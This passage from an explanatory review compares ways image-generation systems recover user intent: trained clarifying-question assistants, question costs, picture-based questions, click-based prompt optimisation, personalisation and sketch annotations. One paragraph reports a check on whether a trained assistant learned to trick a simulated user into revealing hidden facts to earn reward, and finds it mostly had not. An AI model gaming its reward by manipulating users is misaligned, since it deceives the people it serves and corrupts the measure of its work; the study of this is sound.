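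The reward was the share of hidden facts that appeared in the assistant's final description. If *H* is the set of *k* hidden facts, *z* the final description, and χᵢ(*z*) is 1 when *z* passes the check for fact *i* and 0 otherwise, then

$$u_{\mathrm{rec}}(z) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i \in H} \chi_i(z)$$

The training method resembles PromptEnhancer's, and each round uses 32 conversations for each of eight requests. The important difference is that the reward depends on what one simulated user wanted but didn't say, so the assistant earns more reward by finding it out.

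### Training improved the asking and not the guessing

The table shows the percentage of hidden facts that each assistant recovered on the test requests. When an assistant asked questions, it asked as many as there were hidden facts, and the patient user answered them all.

| What the assistant did | Untrained | Trained with the patient user | Trained with the impatient user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked nothing | 14.8 | 13.6 | 18.2 |
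| Asked one question per hidden fact | 27.7 | 78.2 | 76.4 |

In the top row, the assistant was told to fill in the most likely choice wherever something important was missing, much as a rewriter does, and it recovered about one hidden fact in seven. When the untrained assistant could ask questions, it asked more than eight on average but gained only 13 points, so being able to ask helps little if an assistant asks badly. Training with the patient user added about 50 points to what the assistant recovered by asking, but changed what it recovered by guessing by about one point.

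The 14.8 percent is probably lower than the share of missing details a rewriter could guess in ordinary prompts. A larger language model would probably guess better, and a description of at most 180 words has limited room for guesses. More importantly, the program tended to hide important facts, whereas people tend to state the main subject and leave out what seems obvious. Few people who wanted a sign with a horse and buggy would leave those out of the prompt. The gap between the rows of the table is better evidence than the 14.8 percent, because the same assistant worked on the same requests in both rows.

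M R and colleagues also checked whether the assistant had learned to trick the simulated user into revealing everything, and found that it mostly hadn't. Of the hidden facts in the user's answers to the patient-trained assistant, the user volunteered only 1 percent. But the assistant had asked for 81 percent by naming a general topic, such as the background, and for only 18 percent by naming the exact property. Broad questions depend on the user to think of what is relevant. About 31 percent of answers contained two or more hidden facts, despite the instruction to give one thing at a time.

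Real people may be worse than simulated users at supplying what was left out. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 people with an ordinary simulated user on planning tasks such as routing vehicles. When the planner proposed something that wouldn't work, 43 percent of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7 percent of the simulated user's. These tasks have little in common with image requests, but the gap is a good reason not to trust the 78.2 percent figure until real people have tried the assistant.

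### The same assistants with real people

M R and colleagues ran such a test, with 76 participants and 456 rounds. In each round, a participant saw one of the test photographs, wrote a prompt for it, and then answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. The assistant wrote the final description, and the generator made a single picture from it. Each participant played three rounds with the untrained assistant and three with the one trained on the patient user. The team promised a bonus for pictures that closely matched the photographs.

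| Average per round | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Length of the round, in seconds | 533.7 | 439.9 |
| Words in questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Gain in similarity, final text to full description | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
| Gain in similarity, final picture to photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The last two rows show how much closer the result came to the target than the participant's first prompt, or a picture made from that prompt. With the trained assistant, people answered about two fewer questions and got roughly twice the improvement. Its advantage for pictures was 0.0075. The study reports a larger advantage, 0.0141, when it compares rounds with equal numbers of answers, but people got less than that because they answered fewer questions with the trained assistant. These are small changes on a similarity scale, and the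 study didn't test whether people could see the difference.

The trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer than the untrained assistant's, and people's answers were about 17 words longer. The trained assistant tended to ask what a part of the scene should include, while the untrained one asked things like "What color are the lanterns?" Rounds with the trained assistant were shorter only because people answered fewer questions. At an equal number of answers, rounds with the untrained assistant were an estimated two seconds shorter, a difference far within the margin of error.

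The study doesn't explain why people stopped sooner. They may have felt they had said enough, as M R and colleagues suggest, or the longer questions may have tired them. Nobody asked participants whether they were satisfied with the picture or how much effort the questions took.

The experiment also had no group whose prompts the assistant rewrote without asking questions, so it can't show how much asking adds to rewriting for real people. A straight-line fit to the results predicts that with no answers, the untrained assistant's final picture would be slightly further from the photograph than one made from the participant's own prompt (a change of −0.008), and the trained assistant's would be slightly closer (about +0.007). This is weak evidence, because participants chose how many questions to answer, but it gives no sign that rewriting alone would have helped much.

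Participants could look at the target throughout, as in the DALL-E experiment with hidden rewriting, so they always had an answer available. Someone who is still deciding what they want may not. Participants' first prompts were also long, with a median of 74 words, which left less to ask about than a five-word request like Sarah's. Good questions might help more with shorter prompts.

Finally, the study compared one small assistant only with the same assistant before training. A larger model might ask good questions without special training, as Hahn and colleagues' principle-following version did in simulation. But a more capable model won't necessarily do so. In Tang and colleagues' planning tasks, four of the most capable recent models uncovered 39 to 52 percent of the facts that changed the best plan, and 32 to 41 percent of similar-sounding facts that made no difference. They planned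 much better when they had all the facts from the start, so their main weakness was finding out what they needed to know.

### What questions cost the user

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) subtract a fixed penalty *c* from the value of each question. Their assistant asks the question with the highest net value and stops when none is above zero. Whether it asks therefore depends on how ambiguous the request is, how much a mistake would matter, and how much effort an answer takes. They tested this on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping. For assistants that asked a set number of questions, the overall benefit rose with the first few questions, then fell as the penalties added up.

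A rule like this depends on accurate estimates. When questions carried the highest penalty tested in the guessing games, an assistant that asked none scored 0, while Dong and colleagues' method scored −0.96 because it still asked too many.

A fixed penalty per question also treats "What colour is the sofa?" and a 40-word query about the whole background as equal effort. In the human study, users gave the trained assistant fewer answers than the untrained one (2.81 against 4.90), but the word count was 37 percent higher. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) instead bases the penalty on message length, starting at a set number of words and rising from there. Neither method measures how hard a question is to think about.

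Questions can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or a flat, and half of them first answered two clarifying questions. Some recommendations contained a planted mistake that broke one of the user's stated requirements. People who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including the wrong ones. They were more likely to miss a mistake in the part of the decision that a question had covered.

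The equivalent for the catalogue picture would be a user who asks for a square table, answers a question about the wood, gets a round oak table and approves it because the oak is right. The effect may be weaker for images, since a wrong table is easier to notice than a wrong clause in a lease, but nobody seems to have tested this. People can be more satisfied after answering questions even when the result is wrong, so asking M R and colleagues' participants how satisfied they were wouldn't have settled whether they got what they meant.

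### When a default beats a question

A truthful answer from the user can't make a well-run system's results worse on average, because the system could ignore it. But answering takes time and effort, so a good default is often better than a question. The simplest case is when nearly everyone wants the same thing. Another is when the user can see a mistake and fix it easily, which image generators often allow.

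Suppose a default is right with probability *p*, answering a question costs the user *c*, and correcting a wrong picture costs *r*. If one correction always fixes the problem, drawing first is cheaper on average when

$$(1-p)\,r < c$$

In the invented hiking example, a mountain is right for six people in ten. Drawing it without asking is therefore better if correcting the picture is less than two and a half times as much trouble as answering a question. For a wedding picture of two people, where the default might be right 95 percent of the time, a correction could be up to 20 times as much trouble. Asking makes more sense when each picture is slow or expensive to make, when fixing one detail spoils another, or when the user might not notice the mistake.

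Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an assistant that makes this comparison for each request by simulating how the user might answer a question or correct a result. In tests on ambiguous factual questions, again with simulated users, it asked fewer questions when the user could correct it afterwards. It also needed fewer exchanges in total, counting the corrections, than the other methods tested.

In the human study by M R and colleagues, the generator made only one picture, at the very end, so questions were the only way to fix anything after the first prompt. The same questions would probably be less useful in an ordinary app, where the first picture appears within seconds and the user can ask for changes.

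### Stopping too early

An assistant that can ask questions must also decide when it has asked enough. Participants made that decision in the human study, but in some of the simulated tests the assistant made it, up to a limit of twice the number of hidden facts. In those tests, the untrained assistant rarely asked anything, although it was instructed to continue if anything that could matter was still unclear.

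The trained assistants asked more questions but still stopped early. There were about 8.6 hidden facts on average. With the patient user, the assistant trained on that user asked 1.86 fewer questions than there were hidden facts, and the one trained on the impatient user asked 4.78 fewer. The share of facts they recovered fell by about 8 and 13 points, respectively. This isn't surprising, since training never gave them practice at stopping. The program or the simulated user always set the number of questions, and the reward neither penalized questions nor trained the assistants to judge when to continue.

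It is less clear whether the assistants stopped asking too soon for the user's good. The first lost an average of about 4.5 points per skipped question, and the second lost 2.8. When they asked the full number of questions, each one added about 7 points on average over not asking at all. The skipped questions were therefore less useful than average, and a busy user might have been glad to miss them. Training with a realistic penalty for each question would encourage the assistant to weigh the question's benefit against the burden on the user, but the researchers would first have to find out how large that penalty should be.

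More thinking doesn't seem to solve the problem. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let ordinary reasoning models think for longer, the models asked for clarification less often. They apparently used the extra thinking to improve their answers to requests they might have misunderstood.

A service could let the user decide how many questions to answer by showing them one at a time beside a button that makes the picture. The user would still have to be able to answer them. In the simulated tests, users stated no preference in about one answer in six because the description didn't cover the point. A real user may have a preference but be unable to put it into words, which is why Wen and colleagues ask their questions with pictures.

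## Can choosing between pictures, or a record of past choices, supply what users cannot put into words?

People generally recognise what they want more easily than they can describe it. Someone who wants the faded look of an old holiday snapshot may not know the photographic terms for it, yet pick it out at once from a row of samples. Some people have no preference until they see the options. One person who tried Adaptive Prompt Elicitation, the system in the walkthrough with Sarah's hiking icon, told Wen and colleagues that a question about lighting "made me realize I cared about that".

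Choosing among several pictures can help in both cases. The choice depends on what the user wants, so it provides new evidence about the user that the generator's first picture does not.

### Questions answered with pictures

Adaptive Prompt Elicitation keeps a list of visual features and the value the user wants for each. For "an app icon for hiking", the list might start with just the image type and theme. A language model proposes other features that could matter, such as the main motif or the background colour. It also writes several complete guesses at what the user wants that fit the list so far. If six guesses in ten contain a mountain and four contain a boot, the system treats a mountain as 60 percent likely.

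It then scores a possible question about each feature *v*:

$$\mathrm{score}(v) = \alpha_v\, H(v) = -\,\alpha_v \sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of option *i*, *H* is the entropy, and α_v is how much the feature affects whether the picture fits the user's intent. The system asks the highest-scoring question next. Hahn and colleagues' verbal assistant also multiplied importance by uncertainty.

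Suppose the motif has an importance of 0.9 and the background colour 0.3 (both weights are invented). The six-to-four split gives the motif an entropy of 0.97 bits, and four equally likely colours have an entropy of 2 bits. Multiplying importance by entropy gives scores of 0.87 for the motif and 0.60 for the colour, so the system asks about the motif first, even though the colour is more uncertain. Once Sarah picks the mountain, the motif's entropy drops to zero. The language model then writes new guesses that all contain a mountain, and the system may ask about the colour next.

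The system asks the question by making a sample picture for each option. It keeps the seed and settings the same and changes only the words for that feature, so the samples should differ mainly in that respect. Sarah clicks on one, or chooses "Other" and types an answer. She can also edit the list directly. When she submits the list, a language model writes guidelines for prompting that particular generator, then turns the list into a prompt. This last step is a kind of prompt rewriting that uses Sarah's choices as well as her five words.

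The estimates come from a language model, as they do in Hahn and colleagues' assistant. Participants in the human study found only 53 percent of the questions useful.

### How far rewriting got without the questions

Wen and colleagues first tested the system with simulated users and compared it with automatic rewriting. One set of tests used 29 professional design tasks from the IDEA-Bench benchmark. A language model played the user, answering up to 15 questions based on a detailed prompt that the system could not see. The researchers then compared the final pictures with reference pictures that a generator had made from the detailed prompt.

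They measured similarity with DINOv2, a network that captures what a picture contains, and with DreamSim, the second similarity measure in the DALL-E experiment. The table shows results overall and for five of the nine kinds of task.

| Task | DINOv2: original prompt | DINOv2: rewritten | DINOv2: picture questions | DreamSim: original prompt | DreamSim: rewritten | DreamSim: picture questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
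| All 29 tasks | 0.471 | 0.513 | 0.613 | 0.554 | 0.557 | 0.621 |
| Interior design | 0.362 | 0.619 | 0.671 | 0.576 | 0.634 | 0.707 |
| Logos | 0.396 | 0.567 | 0.631 | 0.480 | 0.489 | 0.568 |
| Posters | 0.319 | 0.465 | 0.586 | 0.545 | 0.569 | 0.592 |
| Paintings | 0.386 | 0.372 | 0.456 | 0.555 | 0.554 | 0.601 |
| Business cards | 0.474 | 0.453 | 0.499 | 0.477 | 0.471 | 0.508 |

Wen and colleagues describe the improvement from rewriting as minimal. That is fair for the overall DreamSim score, which rose by only 0.003, but the DINOv2 score rose by 71 percent for interior design, 46 percent for posters and 43 percent for logos. For interior design, rewriting achieved more than four fifths of the DINOv2 gain from the picture questions, without asking the user anything.

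The overall figure is small partly because it averages these gains with six other kinds of task, where the change on DINOv2 ranged from −0.021 to +0.049. The size of the gain also depends on the measure, since rewriting made a big difference for logos on DINOv2 and almost none on DreamSim. Perhaps the rewriter added what a finished logo usually has, which made the pictures more like the reference in content, but couldn't infer the particular look in the brief. The reference pictures also came from detailed prompts, so any detailed prompt might have produced a slightly closer match.

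These figures are rough because there were only about three tasks of each kind, but they fit the earlier argument about defaults, since a language model can predict what furnished rooms generally contain.

Asking questions mattered more than the formula for choosing them. When a language model chose the questions without the formula, the overall scores were 0.596 on DINOv2 and 0.611 on DreamSim, close to the full system's. On DesignBench, where the simulated user had a target picture, none of the methods made much difference. All the DINOv2 scores, including the one for the original prompts, were between 0.664 and 0.679.

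### The same system with 128 people

In the human study, each participant got one of eight open tasks, such as picturing their ideal room or designing a poster for a celebration. Half used Adaptive Prompt Elicitation and half wrote and edited prompts by hand, for up to 15 minutes. They then rated how well the system had helped them get what they wanted. On a scale from 4 to 28, the average total was 21.84 with the picture questions and 18.23 without, which Wen and colleagues report as a 19.8 percent improvement in "perceived alignment".

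The participants had their own intentions, so the result is more relevant to ordinary use than one from a target-image task. But the questionnaire is mostly about the system's help. Participants rated statements about, for example, whether it had clarified what they wanted or made them think of a wider range of pictures. Only one of the eight statements is explicitly about the image not matching what the person had aimed for.

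The comparison was also with manual prompting, not automatic rewriting. One group got pictures from the short prompts they typed, while a language model turned the other group's choices into a long prompt. In one published example, a 21-word request for a bedroom grew to 160 words. Some of the 19.8 percent may therefore come from the prompt writing rather than the choices. A third group, whose prompts a language model expanded without asking the user anything, would have separated the two effects. The simulated interiors suggest that such a group might have done quite well on some tasks.

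People using the picture questions generated 4.88 images on average before they were satisfied, compared with 8.06 for those writing prompts by hand. The 4.88 excludes the sample pictures shown with the questions. Participants answered about 10.6 questions each, with four samples per question, so the generator made more than 40 extra pictures per person. Looking at them didn't seem to be a burden, since the two groups reported similar workloads, but a service would have to pay to generate them.

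Picture questions may also make up for a lack of practice. Among people who wrote their own prompts, those who used image generators at least weekly gave higher average ratings than the rest (19.73 against 17.56), though the difference could be due to chance. With the picture questions, the two groups' averages were almost identical.

The bedroom example shows how hard it is to tell what the participant originally wanted. The final prompt included pastel murals, pop art and lighting strips under the furniture, none of which appeared in the original request. The participant may have discovered that they liked these things, or just picked the best of the available options. Participants chose "Other" for only 4.6 percent of their answers, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge could mean that the options were good or that typing an alternative was too much trouble.

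### Learning only from clicks

A system can also learn from which pictures a person prefers, instead of asking questions. *Bridging the Intention-Expression Gap* uses relevance feedback, a method common in image search, in which people mark the results that suit them. *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback* (2024) applies the idea to prompts by repeatedly having the user choose the better of two pictures. It takes the prompts for both pictures from a fixed list, so it can only find pictures that those prompts produce.

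*Preference-Guided Prompt Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (Li, Liao and Holz, 2026) removes that limit by having a language model write new prompts as the user picks pictures. The user types a short prompt that names the essential objects. The model expands it in nine different ways, and the user selects one or more of the nine resulting pictures.

The system produces the next nine prompts in three ways. It keeps the prompts behind the selected pictures. It has a language model describe how the selected prompts differ from the rejected ones, then changes some of the rejected prompts to make them more like the selected ones. It also creates new prompts by combining and varying the selected ones. If the user picked two pictures, the next round has two kept prompts, three adjusted ones and four new ones.

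In one example, the user prefers a rustic, sepia-toned crossroads to a bright cyberpunk one. The language model infers a liking for vintage scenes and golden light, then adjusts the rejected prompts to match. When the adjusted prompts become too similar to the kept ones, the system makes larger changes so that the user doesn't see nine nearly identical pictures. A final check restores any missing objects from the original request.

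The language model compares the prompts, not the pictures. If Sarah selects an icon because the generator drew a small winding path that the prompt didn't mention, the system cannot determine why she liked it.

Li and colleagues tested the method with 16 people, who each made eight images, four to match a target and four of their own choosing. The participants used four tools, and the table shows what each tool required.

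| Tool | What the user did after seeing the pictures |
|---|---|
| PromptCharm | Edited the prompt, with suggested rewrites and styles |
| DSPy | Selected pictures and wrote feedback |
| Clarifying questions, by Hahn and colleagues' method | Selected pictures, edited prompts and answered questions |
| Preference-guided optimisation | Selected pictures |

Using only clicks, people were satisfied after fewer than four rounds on average, compared with more than six with PromptCharm. They also spent less time than with any other tool and reported less mental effort. Some thought there were too many clarifying questions.

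PromptCharm suggests rewritten prompts, so it is the closest thing here to a comparison with automatic rewriting. But people also edited those prompts by hand, so the study doesn't show how well rewriting alone would have worked. Comparing the number of rounds isn't fair either, because people who saw nine pictures per round had more to choose from than people using PromptCharm. The time measure left out the roughly 20 seconds each batch of nine took to generate. The main result is when participants said they were satisfied, not how close the picture came to the target.

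People felt less able to express themselves when they could only click. This is a drawback for users who know exactly what is wrong with a picture. Someone who could have typed "Make the sky darker" may instead have to wait several rounds for a darker sky to appear.

### When the missing thing never appears

Two of the 32 attempts with preference-guided optimisation failed, both when people were making images of their own choosing. One participant wanted Jörmungandr, the sea serpent of Norse mythology, but couldn't remember the name. They described a big creature with a long, coiled body, sharp teeth and scary eyes. The system tried several fantasy creatures over ten rounds and never produced the right one, though other aspects of the picture matched what the person wanted.

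Such a user would have recognised the serpent at once, but could have chosen it only if one of the pictures already showed it. Li and colleagues say that a missing key element, such as the main object, is hard to recover from clicks because there are so many possibilities and each click reveals so little. Their method assumes that the user can name the essential objects and needs help with the style, mood and other details.

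Their simulated tests made the same assumption, since the hidden goal in each was an existing prompt with a particular visual style added. Preference-guided optimisation improved on plain paraphrasing by 19.6 percent, while two automatic methods that revise prompts without a user's choices improved on it by 6.5 and 8.1 percent. Using users' choices therefore has a clear advantage when the missing information is a style.

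Sarah could probably choose easily between a mountain and a boot, since a batch of nine hiking icons may well contain both. But if her club's mascot is a marmot with a red scarf, she could click for a long time before one appeared. Asking her "Is there anything the icon must include?" would get the answer immediately.

In the other failed attempt, the participant wanted many distinct features. They found a promising picture early, but also selected others because each had a feature they hoped to add. Those pictures had unwanted features too, and the system couldn't distinguish them from the wanted ones. Li and colleagues suggest letting users read and edit the prompt in such cases.

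### Using a person's history

A service loses the clicks from a session once the picture is done, unless it saves them. In *Tailored Visions* (2024), an early form of personalised rewriting, Chen, Zhang and colleagues used a person's earlier prompts to rewrite new ones. If someone who has often asked for soft watercolours types "a fox", the rewriter can add that style instead of the one most people would like.

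Some later systems represent the user's taste without putting it into words. *Premier* (2026) learns an embedding for each user, a list of numbers that represents their preferences, and uses it to adjust image generation. The embedding could capture a taste that the user couldn't describe, but it is harder for them to inspect and correct than a phrase like "soft watercolour".

A record of past choices gives the rewriter separate evidence about each user, so it can make different guesses for two people who type the same five words. How much this helps depends on how closely the new request resembles the old ones.

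Always following a person's watercolour habit works better than guessing the style without their history only if the habit holds for a larger share of their new requests than the guesses would get right. For "a fox", with four equally likely styles, a guess would be right 25 percent of the time, so the habit is worth following even if it holds only half the time. For a warning sign on a workshop door, nearly everyone wants a plain symbol, so a guess might be right 95 percent of the time, and a watercolour would almost certainly be wrong.

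Past choices are therefore most useful for details that the request leaves open, and most likely to mislead when the picture's purpose already determines those details. They can also mislead when someone wants a change or is making a picture for a client or a child. They are a better guide to style than to subject, since twenty pictures of mountains show that Sarah likes mountains, but her club may still want a picture of a boot.

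A record can also contain things the user never chose. If a hidden rewriter keeps adding sunsets and the user doesn't bother to remove them, the history will seem to show a love of sunsets, and rewriting based on that history could add more. Pictures that a person selected from several alternatives are better evidence than pictures they merely didn't reject.

Even choices from the same session can go out of date. Li and colleagues note that preferences may shift as people see more pictures, so that earlier selections pull the prompt towards something they no longer want. They suggest giving recent choices more weight or discarding the oldest. They also propose reusing prompts that worked for the same person before, such as a designer who always favours the same colours, but they haven't tested either idea.

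In the most direct test of personalised rewriting, several people would type the same prompt. Each would then compare two unlabelled pictures, one based on their own history and one based on somebody else's. If they didn't prefer the one based on their own history, the rewriter would only be making pictures that people like in general.

### Starting without a clear idea

The formula for the best prompt assumes that the user has a fixed intent, θ\*. Wen and colleagues make the same assumption when they choose questions, and they say their method is better suited to people with a goal than to open-ended exploration. A user who has only a topic does not yet have an intent for a rewriter to recover.

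In *Exploration vs. Fixation*, Wen, Phung and colleagues (2025) describe HAICo, a system they built for such people. They worry that ordinary chatbots produce a finished image straight away, which users then keep adjusting instead of considering other ideas. HAICo starts with a grid of idea cards, each with a title, a small picture and a short description. It instructs its language model to look for ideas in distant fields, such as mythology, history and internet culture. Users can ask for more ideas, edit them or write their own before they generate a full image.

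Once users have an image, they can type a vague request to change it in HAICo, which breaks the request into named choices and offers a menu of options for each. For instance, a user whose poster showed a cow could choose to make the cow a friendly mascot, a playful coach or a tour guide.

In the study, 24 people used HAICo and ChatGPT to make posters on topics such as spending less time on phones. Both tools used the same OpenAI models.

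| Average result | ChatGPT | HAICo |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct ideas tried | 2.04 | 2.88 |
| Requests for changes, per idea | 2.94 | 1.56 |
| Novelty of the posters, from 1 to 5 | 2.41 | 3.22 |
| Usability, from 0 to 100 | 64.2 | 81.3 |

Five raters judged each poster's novelty and how well it would promote the behaviour, without knowing which system had produced it. HAICo helped people reach more original ideas, but the ratings for promoting the behaviour did not differ significantly between systems. Nearly all the participants had a background in computing, so HAICo may work differently for others.

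Thirteen people said the idea cards helped them get started. One said that at the beginning, "you may not know what you really want". But five thought ChatGPT was still useful when they already had a clear picture in mind, and two felt that HAICo left them choosing among its ideas instead of creating their own.

HAICo set each menu to its best guess at what the user meant, but people changed at least one of these defaults in 74.8 percent of their refinements. If a hidden rewriter had applied the defaults, most of the pictures would have differed from what people chose when they could see the alternatives.

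That doesn't mean three quarters of the guesses were wrong, because one refinement could have several menus, and people may change an option out of curiosity. Seven participants mentioned options they wouldn't have thought of, including one who had asked for Mexican-style art and accepted a suggestion of Aztec style. These participants might have been happy with the default if they had never seen the menu. Users like these form their intent partly by seeing the alternatives.

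### Drawing on the picture

Some wishes are clear to the person but hard to put into a sentence. "Move the lamp a little to the left and make it about as tall as the chair" is long and still leaves room for error. An arrow and a line drawn on the image can show both the lamp's new position and its height. They also show whose left the person means, which is unclear in Hutchinson and colleagues' example of a house with a tree to its left.

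In *Enhancing Generative AI Image Refinement with Scribbles and Annotations*, Park, George and colleagues (2026) first asked seven professional designers how they would mark up pictures on a tablet. The designers used arrows, circles and short notes to move or resize objects and to copy a pattern from one object to another. They preferred typing to specify several exact attributes, such as a Santa hat in wine-red velvet with sequins, or to change the whole picture's style. Too many notes cluttered the image, and some designers doubted that a generator could read their handwriting.

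The team then built a prototype and tested it with 30 designers and design students. Each participant requested changes in three ways: with typed instructions and a brush to select the area to change, with pen marks alone, and with both text and pen marks. Pen marks made spatial changes clearer and faster to request and reduced the workload, while text remained effective for materials, object types and overall style. Participants rated the combination highest. To add a new object, they often needed to sketch where it should go and type what it was, but they usually moved objects or changed patterns with the pen alone.

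Some of the pen's advantage may come from the equipment, because participants using the text version selected areas with a mouse, as in many commercial tools. The participants also had design training, and people who seldom draw might find scribbling less natural. But drawing an arrow takes little skill, and it gives the system a position that no rewriter could have worked out from the original prompt.
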